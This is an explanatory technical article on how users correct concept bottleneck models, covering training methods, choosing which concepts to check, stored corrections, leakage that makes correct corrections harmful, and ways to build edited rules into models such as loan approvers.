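Suppose a junk mail filter uses three concepts: whether a message impersonates a company, whether it puts the reader under time pressure, and whether the user has written to the sender before. Its $f$ gives them weights of 2, 1 and −1.5 and adds a constant, called the bias, of −1.5. A fake parcel notice arrives, and $g$ predicts 0.2 for impersonation, 0.9 for time pressure and 0.1 for earlier contact. The score is

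$$2(0.2)+1(0.9)-1.5(0.1)-1.5=-0.35$$

The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns a score $s$ into a probability. Here it gives a 0.41 probability of junk, so the notice goes to the inbox.

The user notices that the sender's address doesn't belong to the courier, and she changes impersonation from 0.2 to 1. The score becomes

$$2(1)+1(0.9)-1.5(0.1)-1.5=1.25$$

The probability rises to 0.78 and the notice goes to the junk folder.

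She didn't have to say how much impersonation should count, because $f$ already had a weight for it. She also didn't have to know the correct label. This helps when identifying birds, since most people can see the colour of a wing but can't name the species. But her correction can't fix a mistake in $f$. If training had given impersonation a weight of zero, setting the concept to 1 wouldn't have changed the prediction.

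Correcting a concept also doesn't show whether it causes the outcome being predicted. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which often accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's estimate of the swelling can still make its arthritis grade more accurate, because swelling is good evidence of arthritis.

### Training for accuracy or for corrections

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two functions, including independent and sequential training. In *independent* training, $g$ learns to predict the concepts, and $f$ separately learns to predict the answer from the concepts' true values. When the model is in use, however, $f$ receives $g$'s predictions, which are less reliable than the true values. *Sequential* training avoids this mismatch by training $g$ first and then training $f$ on $g$'s predictions, so that $f$ can adapt to $g$'s usual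 errors.

*Joint* training adjusts both functions together to minimize

$$\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

Here $L_Y$ penalizes wrong answers, $L_{C_j}$ penalizes wrong values of concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept penalties. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle units needn't match the concepts they're named after. A very large $\lambda$ gives the same result as sequential training.

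The table shows the errors before any corrections. The x-ray column gives the root-mean-square error, which measures how far the predicted grade typically is from the correct one on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | Birds misclassified | X-ray error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

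The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on birds but not on x-rays. Koh and colleagues tested corrections with a simulated user. Correcting two concepts cut the x-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When the simulated user corrected all ten, the independent model had the lowest error of the three, although it had been slightly worse than the other two before any corrections. Its $f$ had been trained on true concept values, which are what corrections supply.

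In the sequential and joint bird models, $f$ takes raw scores, which can be any number, so "yes" has no obvious equivalent. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". When they trained a joint model on probabilities instead, it responded better to corrections, but its error before corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

A developer may have to choose between a model that is more accurate without corrections and one that makes better use of them. In a jointly trained model, even a correct correction can make the prediction worse, because units can carry information unrelated to their names (a problem called *leakage*). *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports dips in the accuracy of such models partway through a series of correct corrections.

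### Which concept should the user check?

Hardly anyone would check 112 attributes for every photo of a bird. Koh and colleagues had their simulated user correct the attributes in random order, and many of those corrections were probably irrelevant to the photo. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) compared random choice with several more careful rules for choosing what to correct in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*.

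One rule goes by uncertainty and picks the concept whose predicted value is closest to 0.5. In the parcel notice, that is impersonation at 0.2. Another goes by influence and works out how much the user's reply is likely to change the answer. If she said there was no impersonation, the probability of junk would fall by 9.3 percentage points. If she said there was, it would rise by 36.4. The filter considers a "no" four times as likely as a "yes", so the expected shift is

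$$0.8(9.3)+0.2(36.4)\approx 14.7$$

The same calculation gives 4.1 points for time pressure and 5.9 for earlier contact, so impersonation again comes first. Shin and colleagues measure the shift with a different formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it ranks the three concepts in the same order. The two rules can rank concepts differently. If the filter had a fourth concept with a predicted value of 0.5 and a weight of zero, the uncertainty rule would rank it first, even though no reply could affect the filter's answer.

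On the bird photos, a simulated user had to correct 43 concepts to halve the error when choosing them at random, but only 12 when choosing by uncertainty. The advantage is smaller if one question can settle several attributes at once, as "What colour is the wing?" does. The user then had to correct 11 of the 28 groups of attributes when choosing at random and 7 when choosing by uncertainty. These grouped figures are probably closer to what a person would experience. On photos of skin disease, choosing by influence worked best, though its advantage over random choice was smaller than that of uncertainty on the bird photos.

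Calculating influence means running $f$ about twice for every concept, but that takes almost no time compared with asking an expert. A bigger weakness is that both rules rely on the model's own probabilities. If $g$ had given impersonation a probability of 0.01, the uncertainty rule would have ranked it last. Shin and colleagues also tried a rule that picks the concepts with the largest errors, which is possible only when the true values are already known. It did exceptionally well, so better ways of guessing where the errors are could still help.

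Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combined uncertainty and influence and also took account of what each question costs:

$$\text{score}_i=\alpha\,\text{uncertainty}_i+\beta\,\text{influence}_i-\gamma\,\text{cost}_i$$

The program asks about the concept with the highest score, recomputes the scores after each reply, and stops when it reaches a fixed budget. Some questions cost more because they need someone with more training. In a chest x-ray, a non-expert can spot a support device, but recognizing an enlarged heart takes a nurse or a physician, and some other signs take a radiologist. Chauhan and colleagues first adjusted the model's probabilities to match how often it was right, then tuned $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on held-out data. With five questions per case, they report accuracy gains of 5–10% over competing methods on birds, chest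 x-rays and knee x-rays. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) likewise found that choosing concepts for each case took fewer corrections than following a fixed ranking.

Even well-chosen questions can take more work than they save. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, consider a model that decides a case only when it is confident and leaves the rest to a person. They define the work saved as the share of cases the model decides minus the average share of concepts a person checks. In one of their tests, the model judges whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. For example, the model might decide 20% of boards unaided and 40% with help. If a person checks an average of two concepts per board, the work saved rises from 20% to about 33%. If the person checks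 an average of six, it falls to about 18%, so helping takes more work than it saves.

### Making a correction last

The user's correction to the parcel notice changes neither $g$ nor $f$, so the filter will let a nearly identical notice through next week. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with *concept bottleneck memory models*, which store corrections outside the model and reuse them on similar cases.

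When a user corrects a concept for a message, the system saves the message's encoding in the *mistake memory* and the correction, "impersonation: 1", in the *intervention memory*, with a link to that encoding. The encoding is the list of numbers that the network computes just before it predicts the concepts. For each new message, the system computes the encoding and finds the nearest one in the mistake memory. If the distance between them is below a threshold, the system applies the linked correction and $f$ recomputes the answer. Otherwise the model works as usual.

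Real encodings are long, but this example uses only two numbers. Suppose the fake notice has the encoding (0.8, 0.3) and next week's fake has (0.7, 0.4). The distance between them is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2}\approx0.14$. A genuine notice from the courier has (0.6, 0.5), which is about 0.28 away from the stored mistake. With a threshold of 0.2, the correction applies to the new fake but not to the genuine notice. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter would treat the genuine notice as an impersonation too.

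The threshold determines how widely a correction applies. Steinmann and colleagues set it using data with known answers. They filled the memory with the model's mistakes on one part of the data, then looked for the largest threshold at which reusing the corrections did not reduce accuracy on another part.

The tests of the memory used altered bird photos and two sets of handwritten digits, where the concept is the digit and the answer is whether it is odd or even. One set of digits had hardly any nines in the training data, and the other had colour as a spurious cue. All the corrections were simulated. The table compares the memory with fine-tuning, which trains the network further on the data behind the same corrections.

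| Test | Original accuracy | With memory | With fine-tuning | Accuracy where the system reused a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bird photos | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% | 5.0% → 88.7% |
| Digits with few nines | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% | 22.5% → 93.7% |
| Coloured digits | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% | 20.1% → 85.9% |

The results in the last column are impressive, but the overall gains are much smaller because the system seldom found a close enough match. The bird figures imply that it reused corrections on only about 5% of the photos, although the model was wrong on 35% of them. The bird test was also fairly easy for a memory, because the test photos were blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of the photos that the stored corrections came from. The digit results are better evidence that a correction can carry over to new cases, because those corrections and test images came from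 different parts of the data.

Fine-tuning gave higher accuracy in two of the three tests. However, a memory of corrections takes effect without further training, and a developer can read it and delete wrong entries, which the system would otherwise reuse as readily as right ones.

The mistake memory can also help decide which cases a person should check, since a case that resembles past mistakes is likely to be wrong too. On ordinary bird photos, this worked about as well as looking for answers with low confidence. It worked better when each species' training photos had a coloured patch in the corner that was missing from the test photos. In that test, given a random wrong case and a random right case, the memory ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 85% of the time, compared with 77% for low confidence. Both methods had access to a few photos without the patch.

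### Changing what a concept means

Sometimes a user wants to change a concept itself, not just correct its value for one message. For example, a filter may report time pressure whenever a message contains a date, and she would have to correct it almost every day unless she could redefine the concept. She might also want to delete a concept, or add one that the developers never thought of, such as "bills me for something I didn't order".

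Deleting a concept from a standard model is easy, because a developer can set its weight to zero, though $f$ may then need retraining to compensate. Adding a concept is harder, because $g$ has never learned to detect it and $f$ has no weight for it. Redefining a concept requires changing $g$, which is usually a large neural network that nobody can edit by hand.

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) makes this part of the model editable. The system divides an image into parts and matches each part to the most similar *prototype*, one of a limited set of example images. Each part then takes the concepts that a table lists for its prototype. "Blue", for instance, means that some part of the image matches a prototype marked blue. A person can compare each prototype with its listed concepts, and relabel, delete or add prototypes.

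Colamonaco and colleagues tested such edits by training the system on coloured digits with some wrong concept labels. The system learned a few faulty prototypes, such as a picture of a 1 with the label "5". Deleting the faulty prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. These edits are global, because a new label applies to every image part that matches the prototype. Using more prototypes generally makes the system more accurate, but a person then has more of them to check.

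Prototypes also allow one correction to change several concepts in the same image. If a user says that a bird's wing isn't red, the system can rule out every prototype with a red wing, and the next best match may have a different beak as well. This made corrections more effective on the bird photos, where attributes tend to occur together. On photos of celebrities' faces, changing only the corrected concept worked better. Colamonaco and colleagues warn that a correction can also change concepts that were already right.

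In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) spread corrections from general concepts to specific ones. Their model places "dog" inside the region for "animal", and switching off "animal" also switches off "dog". In a simulation, corrections to their model fixed 19% more wrong predictions than the same corrections to a model without this structure.

### Concepts in ordinary words

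Language models offer a way around the fixed list of concepts. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a system that suggests concepts to an expert and, once the expert picks one, suggests others that would work well with it. In *Chat-CBM* (2025), a language model replaces $f$ and reads the concepts as text. It doesn't need a separate weight for each concept, so a user can add a new concept without retraining.

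*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) does not use a fixed list of concepts. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, writes several captions for each photo. A program replaces any class names in the captions with a neutral phrase such as "the object", and a text classifier then predicts the class from the captions alone. Any phrase can serve as a concept, and a person can correct the model by editing a caption.

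The test covered the 20 classes that the classifier most often got wrong in each of three datasets. Adding one phrase to the captions raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points. For birds, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. But a program simulated the corrections, always adding the phrase that the classifier associated most strongly with the true class. A person could choose that phrase reliably only by already knowing the answer, so the gains are closer to an upper limit than to what users would achieve.

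*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger simulation. A language model listed the concepts for each class, and an object detector marked which of them appeared in each photo. The simulated corrections then increased the value of every concept marked as present.

| Photos | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
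|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 81.7% | 87.1% | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| Birds | 76.5% | 83.2% | 60.7% | 9.9% |

As a check, Shi and colleagues increased the same number of concepts after shuffling the labels among the concepts. Accuracy fell to 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on birds, so the gains depended on what the concepts meant. Stronger corrections turned many more right answers into wrong ones.

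These corrections may also have revealed part of the answer. The detector checked each training photo only for concepts listed for its true class. If Shi and colleagues labelled the test photos the same way, a bird could be marked as having a "spotted wing" only if that concept was listed for its species. The earlier bird experiments have a similar weakness, because Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes, which describe a typical member of the species and not necessarily the bird in the photo. They call their bird results optimistic for this reason and because they assume that experts never make mistakes.

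Much of the field's evidence rests on that one collection of photos. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020, and 72 of them used it. Some of its concept labels are wrong or missing. A simulated user also corrects every concept it is told to, whereas the participants in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) often left wrong values unchanged.

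## Can a correct concept correction make a prediction worse?

Yes, a prediction can get worse even when the user is right about the concept. Correct values usually raise a model's average accuracy, but some individual predictions can still change from right to wrong. In the bird test by Shi and colleagues, for example, the net gain of 388 photos already subtracts the ones that corrections made wrong. This can happen because two errors had been cancelling each other out, or because the correction disrupts other information the model holds. With bad training labels or unfamiliar inputs, correct values usually still help, but much less than they should.

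### Two mistakes that cancel out

Suppose a junk filter uses two concepts, $a$ for time pressure and $b$ for earlier contact with the sender, and computes

$$\text{score}=2a-2b-0.5$$

A score above zero means junk. A regular supplier writes that a price offer ends today, so both concepts are present, but the filter wrongly sets both to 0. The message still goes to the inbox, which is correct.

| Concepts the user corrects | Score | Folder |
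|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | Inbox (right) |
| Time pressure only | 1.5 | Junk (wrong) |
| Earlier contact only | −2.5 | Inbox (right) |
| Both | −0.5 | Inbox (right) |

The filter's weights are fine. The two missed concepts push the score in opposite directions, so correcting only time pressure leaves the other error with nothing to offset it. A user who also corrected earlier contact would get the right answer again, but few people check every concept. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes *partial* harm, which comes from correcting only some concepts, from *endpoint* harm, which remains after the user has corrected them all.

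*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes one partial remedy, a model that learns which concepts tend to occur together and, when a user corrects one, revises its estimates of the others. In the example, correcting time pressure would also raise the estimate for earlier contact if the two often went together in this user's mail. If they didn't, the second error would remain.

Concepts that aren't visible in an image cause a different problem. Researchers often enter 0 for them. If a black tern's wings are hidden, for example, "black wing" gets a 0, although the species has black wings. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on bird photos for which the model had predicted every concept correctly. Corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its original level. A correction screen therefore needs a "can't tell" option as well as "no".

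### Information that bypasses the concepts

Leakage is any information about the answer that reaches the final predictor other than through the meaning of the named concepts. For example, it can come through the exact size of a concept's value. Suppose a filter gives time pressure a value of 0.9 in scams and 0.7 in genuine shop offers. Both values mean "yes", but the final predictor can learn to use the difference. If its score is $10a-8$, where $a$ is the time pressure value, a scam scores 1 and a shop offer scores −1, and both go to the right folder. When a user confirms that the shop offer does create time pressure, she changes its value from 0.7 to 1. The score rises to 2 and the offer goes to junk, because her correction removed the difference in values that the filter used to recognize shop offers.

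Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two scores for leakage, one for extra information about the answer and one for extra information about other concepts. A concept leaks information about the answer when

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The model's value for the concept, $\hat C_i$, carries more information about the answer $Y$ than the concept's true value, $C_i$, does.

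Other models, called *hybrid* models, leak by design because they add unnamed units next to the named concepts and let the final predictor use both. Developers add these units because their list of concepts rarely covers everything that matters. A gap in the list encourages leakage even without the extra units. When *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* dropped the most informative half of the bird concepts, one leakage score for a jointly trained model rose from 4.7 to 16.3. The paper also adds a training penalty on information that the concepts retain about the input. With the full list, the penalty cut the score from 4.7 to 2.0, and accuracy then rose steadily over a series of corrections instead of dipping partway.

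### How a true value can raise the error

Verghese and colleagues prove that a correct value can do unlimited damage in a hybrid model. Their construction is abstract, but it works for a program that gives each email a priority. Let $C$ be 1 if the message asks for a reply and $U$ be 1 if it comes from the user's manager. The two are independent, and each is as likely to be 0 as 1. The right priority is

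$$Y=C+bU,\qquad b>1$$

The request is a named concept, and the model's estimate of it, $\hat C$, is wrong with probability $p$. The manager isn't on the list of concepts, so an unnamed unit $Z$ has to carry that information. It does so indirectly, by recording whether $U$ differs from the model's own estimate of the request:

$$Z=\hat C\oplus U$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 0 if two values match and 1 if they differ. The final predictor reverses the operation to recover $U$:

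$$f(c,z)=c+b\,(c\oplus z)$$

If nobody changes $\hat C$, the predictor always recovers $U$, even when $\hat C$ is wrong. The prediction can then be off only by the single point for the request, so the average squared error is $p$.

Now let $b=3$ and take a message that asks for a reply but isn't from the manager. Its priority should be 1. The model misses the request, so $\hat C=0$, $Z=0$ and the predicted priority is 0, one point too low. The user correctly changes the request value to 1. But $Z$ is still 0, which means the request and manager values match, so the predictor now treats the message as coming from the manager. The predicted priority becomes $1+3=4$, three points too high.

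The same thing happens whenever $\hat C$ was wrong, so full correction changes the average squared error from $p$ to $b^2p$. If $b = 3$ and the model misjudges one request in ten, the error rises from 0.1 to 0.9. A larger $b$ would raise it further.

This example is artificial, and the problem comes from how the unit encodes the information. If $Z$ stored $U$ directly, the correction would remove the error completely. But ordinary training doesn't require a network to learn this encoding, because both encodings work equally well until someone makes a correction.

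### The case for keeping some leakage

Removing leakage can make a model less accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that a model can't reliably recognize reptiles if "scales" is missing from its concepts and it has no other way to use that information. In a bird test with only 22 concepts, a model with almost no leakage classified 47.6% of photos correctly, while a hybrid with 500 unnamed units classified 73.3% correctly.

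Some of the leaky models in these tests hardly responded to corrections at all. Espinosa Zarlenga fixed this with an extra training term that replaces every concept with its true value and penalizes any error in the resulting answer:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb E\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\big]$$

The notation $g(x\mid C:=c)$ means the model's internal values after a user has set all the concepts correctly. With this term, the hybrid kept its accuracy and improved as a simulated user corrected more concepts. It also used the concepts much as the non-leaky model did. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, compared with 2.0 without the extra term.

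Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* requires the leaked information to include everything the input reveals about the answer that the named concepts miss. *Localisation* requires the information about each named concept to stay in the part of the model that a correction changes. These conditions are not enough to make corrections safe. The priority example satisfies localisation exactly and comes arbitrarily close to sufficiency as $p$ shrinks, yet the correction does harm.

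Espinosa Zarlenga is also one of the researchers behind that counterexample, and the original defence already included the caveat that the conditions can't guarantee useful corrections, since the final predictor may use the information badly. The accuracy argument still holds, because a developer with an incomplete list of concepts will often get more accurate predictions from a leaky model. But the concepts on the screen then explain only part of the answer, and someone has to test whether corrections help.

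### Concepts learned from wrong labels

A final predictor trained on bad labels can also respond wrongly to a true concept value. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) trained bird models after randomly changing a share of the concept and species labels. The wrong concept labels caused nearly all the damage.

| Labels changed | Accuracy without corrections | Accuracy with every concept corrected |
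|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Corrections still raise accuracy at every level of noise. But at 40% noise, a model with every concept set correctly is less accurate than the clean model with no corrections. This is an extreme test, since changing 50% of yes-or-no labels would make them meaningless. At 10% noise, full correction still gave 98.4% accuracy.

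Corrections can't repair the final predictor's weights, which the noise had distorted. Training with 40% noise left "grey back", which had been important for recognizing Le Conte's sparrow, with hardly any weight, and gave a related concept, "orange upper tail", a negative weight. When a weight has the wrong sign, a correct value pushes the score towards the wrong answer, so individual predictions can get worse even while the average improves.

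The damage was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts. At 40% noise, the model got these right only 40% of the time, compared with 99% for the rest. The damaged concepts included the five most influential ones for 189 of the 200 species.

Park and colleagues tried two remedies, correcting the most uncertain concepts first and training with sharpness-aware minimization, which favours parameters whose exact values matter less. At 20% noise, ten corrections in random order raised accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%. Correcting the most uncertain concepts first raised it to 82.0%, and adding the training method raised it to 85.1%. At 40% noise, accuracy with both remedies was only 12.4% after ten corrections, so they can't replace decent labels.

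The researchers also entered wrong values to imitate experts' mistakes. Models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy from a few wrong values, but models trained on noisy labels lost much more.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Corrections would be especially useful for inputs that confuse a model but not a person, such as a grainy x-ray that a radiologist can still read. But Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that leaky models benefit much less from corrections on such inputs. One model they tested, a *concept embedding model*, represents each concept as a list of numbers that varies from image to image. With only a quarter of the usual bird concepts, it classified 74.4% of clean photos correctly. When they replaced 5% of the pixels with random black and white dots, accuracy fell to 24.1%.

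In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, once the user has corrected every concept, the final predictor receives the same input for a grainy photo as for a clear one, so it is equally accurate on both. In a concept embedding model, the lists still contain some information from the image after the user has corrected every concept. If the image is corrupted, that information is too, and it continues to distort the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*.

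They suggest a minimum standard, which is that a corrected model should be at least as accurate as the best possible guess from the corrected concepts alone. A model that falls below it would do better to ignore the image. Their own design, MixCEM, met the standard in most tests. It gives each concept a fixed list of numbers $\bar c_i$ and adds a part $r_i(x)$ that depends on the image:

$$c_i=\bar c_i+\big(1-H(\hat p_i)\big)\,r_i(x)$$

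$H$ is the entropy of the model's probability for the concept, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when the probability is 0.5. At a probability of 0.99, 92% of the image-dependent part remains, compared with 53% at 0.9 and none at 0.5. Because the models tended to be less certain about corrupted images, this reduces the leak when it is most likely to do harm.

On corrupted animal photos with an incomplete list of concepts, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than the concept embedding model's. On clean photos without corrections, it was at worst about two points less accurate than the best alternative. But MixCEM doesn't always recover its clean-image accuracy. It also may not fully block the leak when an image is so poor that the expert can't judge the concept either.

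### Training against harmful corrections

$\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ uses fully corrected examples, so it does not train the model for cases where a user corrects only some of the concepts. Verghese and colleagues tested this with 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts. They measured loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. In hybrids with ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198, so fully correct information made the predictions worse on average. With $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ added, correcting all 50 lowered the average loss by 0.0019. But when the researchers corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders, the average loss still rose above its starting value at some point in 91.2% of the orders.

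They therefore added a second term, which penalizes any single correction that increases the loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mono}}=\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\ \ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S)\big]$$

$S$ is a random set of concepts that the training program has already corrected, $i$ is the next concept it corrects, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. In the supplier example, correcting time pressure first raises the loss from 0.47 to 1.70, which adds 1.23 to the penalty.

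With both terms, the share of orders with a harmful point fell from 91.2% to 51.4%, and the largest rise in average loss along the way fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78%. The share of harmful orders includes those with even tiny rises in loss, so it makes the problem look worse than it is. Harm was greater when the concepts left out more of what determines the species, so a more complete list of concepts should also help.

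### Less harm or less response?

A model that ignored all corrections would never be harmed by one. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, examine this problem by splitting the effect of corrections into two parts:

$$\text{loss after}=\text{loss before}+\text{harm}-\text{gain}$$

Harm is the total increase in loss from the corrections that made predictions worse, divided by the number of all corrections. Gain is the total decrease from those that helped, divided by the same number. If a model starts with a loss of 0.70 and its corrections bring harm of 0.05 and gain of 0.25, it ends at 0.50. A model that starts at the same loss but responds about half as strongly might have harm of 0.02 and gain of 0.12, and end at 0.60, so its predictions are worse even though its harm is lower. Harm can also be lower because the uncorrected predictions are worse, which leaves less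 room for a correction to do damage.

Lai and colleagues compared two ways of training models to judge breast ultrasound images using concepts such as a lump's shape and margin. One method minimized the average loss over possible corrections, and the other minimized the worst loss. To isolate how the models responded to corrections, the researchers gave both the same uncorrected predictions. Training for the worst case reduced the harm from corrections in all 21 comparisons but reduced the gain by more. On one collection of images, harm fell by 0.039 and gain by 0.073. The 21 comparisons share images and models, so they aren't independent. On 146 cases set aside for a separate test, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

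They then repeated the bird experiment with $\mathcal L_{\text{mono}}$. The penalty again reduced harm for all 80 sets of concepts, but raised the loss for all 80, both before and after corrections. Most of this increase was present before any correction. The researchers could match the penalized model's largest rise in average loss by shrinking an unpenalized model's response to each correction, typically to 13% of its original size. This scaled-down model also had a lower loss than the penalized model throughout. However, average loss rose at some point in 61% of the scaled-down model's correction orders, compared with 45% of the penalized model's.

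After an adjustment for overconfidence, the loss rose by only about 0.005, which means that the penalized model gave the right species a probability about half a percent lower on a typical photo. The stronger objection to $\mathcal L_{\text{mono}}$ is therefore that much of its benefit comes from weakening the response.

One possible reason is that the penalty also applies to useful corrections. If the user in the supplier example corrects "earlier contact" first, the loss falls from 0.47 to 0.08. Correcting "time pressure" then raises it back to 0.47, and the penalty counts this increase as harm even though the message stays in the inbox throughout. In the bird models trained without the penalty, 40% of the penalty that would have applied came from correction steps that lowered the average loss over all photos. A model can easily avoid such penalties by responding less to corrections.

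A penalty at 3% of the original strength achieved 28% of the reduction in harm without raising the loss after partial corrections. Lai and colleagues also trained models on partly corrected examples, with no penalty for harm. This lowered the loss after partial corrections by 0.005 to 0.007 but didn't reduce harm. For a user who wants the best final answer, the lower loss matters more.

A strong response to corrections is an advantage only if the corrections are right. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, compared models on photos of birds, animals and faces. Their model gained more from correct concept values than a concept embedding model did, but it also lost more from wrong ones. They trained each model only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain. How strongly a model should respond probably depends on how often users' corrections are right.

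## How does an edited rule become part of a model?

Correcting a concept usually changes one prediction. An edited rule can change many, so it can do much more good or harm.

Suppose a lender's model learned from past loans, and its explanation for many approvals is the rule "if the applicant earns more than 50,000 and has a master's degree, approve". The lender relaxes its policy, so a loan officer lowers the rule's income threshold to 40,000. An applicant who earns 45,000 and has a master's degree should now get the loan. But the rule comes from a surrogate, so editing it doesn't change the model, and retraining on the old records would teach the model the old policy again. The officer could relabel the records by hand or wait for new ones, but both take time.

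Researchers have found faster ways to put the new threshold into effect. One applies the rule on top of the unchanged model, another generates training examples that fit the rule, and a third converts the edited rules into a neural network.

### A rule on top of an unchanged model

Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, describe an overlay that takes effect as soon as the user saves an edit. They considered a simple filter that approves everyone who meets the new rule, but it would also approve applicants the model had refused for reasons other than low income. Someone who earns 45,000, for example, may also have large debts.

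Their system checks this by altering the applicant's data and running the model again. For each edited rule it stores the old conditions $e$, the new conditions $e'$, and a function $t$ that alters a case $x$ so that

$$e'(x)=1 \iff e(t(x))=1$$

This means the altered case meets the old rule exactly when the real case meets the new one. For the officer's edit, $t$ replaces any income above 40,000 and up to 50,000 with 50,001, and leaves all other incomes unchanged.

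When an application arrives, the system first runs the model on the real data. It then looks for an edited rule whose old or new conditions the applicant meets. If it finds none, it keeps the model's answer. Otherwise, it determines the answer required under the edit, which is the rule's own answer if the applicant meets the new conditions and the opposite answer if she meets only the old ones. If the model already gave the required answer, the system keeps it. If not, the system runs the model again on the altered data. The *soft* version then uses the model's second answer, while the *hard* version always uses the required answer.

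The table shows the result for three applicants with master's degrees whom the model at first refused.

| Income | Soft version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 45,000 | The model's answer for an income of 50,001 | Approve |
| 60,000 | Refuse | Approve |

People who earn 60,000 meet the rule, so the hard version approves them all, even though the officer's edit wasn't about them. This includes any the model refused because of debt.

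The soft version works only if the surrogate's threshold is close to the model's. If the model would approve this applicant only above 56,000, raising her income to 50,001 won't change the decision. Daly and colleagues accept the surrogate's thresholds as an approximation. Edits to categories are cruder. If the officer replaced "master's" with "doctorate", the system would give each applicant with a master's degree a different, randomly chosen qualification before running the model again.

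Daly and colleagues tested the overlay on four public datasets with a simulated user. The soft version improved on the model alone between retrainings, and it usually did better than the hard version. The exception was a dataset of tic-tac-toe positions, where a few rules settle every case. When the model had seen only 2% of the data, retraining it on newly labelled examples soon overtook the soft version, because the soft version relies on the model's answers about altered cases, and a model that has learned very little gives poor ones. The hard version, however, quickly did better than retraining. The simulated user's rules came from the whole dataset, including the test cases, so these results are probably too favourable.

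### Examples made to fit the rule

Daly and colleagues call their overlay a patch, and a lender that keeps adding patches will end up with a system that is hard to maintain. *FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) instead puts the rule into the training data by adding examples that follow it. It works with any training algorithm because, like CAIPI, it changes only the data. FROTE's new examples train the model to give a different answer, whereas CAIPI's altered copies train it to ignore part of the input.

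If the lender allows it, FROTE begins by relabelling old records that contradict the rule. For example, the label of a past applicant with a master's degree and an income of 45,000 changes from "refused" to "approved". FROTE can instead delete such records or leave them as they are.

It then generates new records in batches. It picks an existing record $x_i$ that meets the rule, finds the five most similar records that also meet it, and chooses one of those, $x_j$, at random. For each numerical column, the new record gets a value somewhere between the two:

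$$x_{\text{new}}=x_i+\omega\,(x_j-x_i)$$

Here $\omega$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the two applicants earn 42,000 and 48,000 and $\omega$ is 0.5, the new applicant earns 45,000. Categorical columns, such as occupation, take the most common value among the five neighbours. The label comes from the rule, so the new applicant is labelled as approved.

After each batch, FROTE retrains the model on the enlarged dataset and computes a score:

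$$\text{score}=\tfrac12\,(\text{agreement with the rule})+\tfrac12\,(F_1\text{ elsewhere})$$

Agreement is how often the model gives the rule's answer on cases the rule covers. The $F_1$ score measures how well the model's answers match the old labels on all other cases. FROTE keeps the batch if the score rises; otherwise it discards the batch and tries another.

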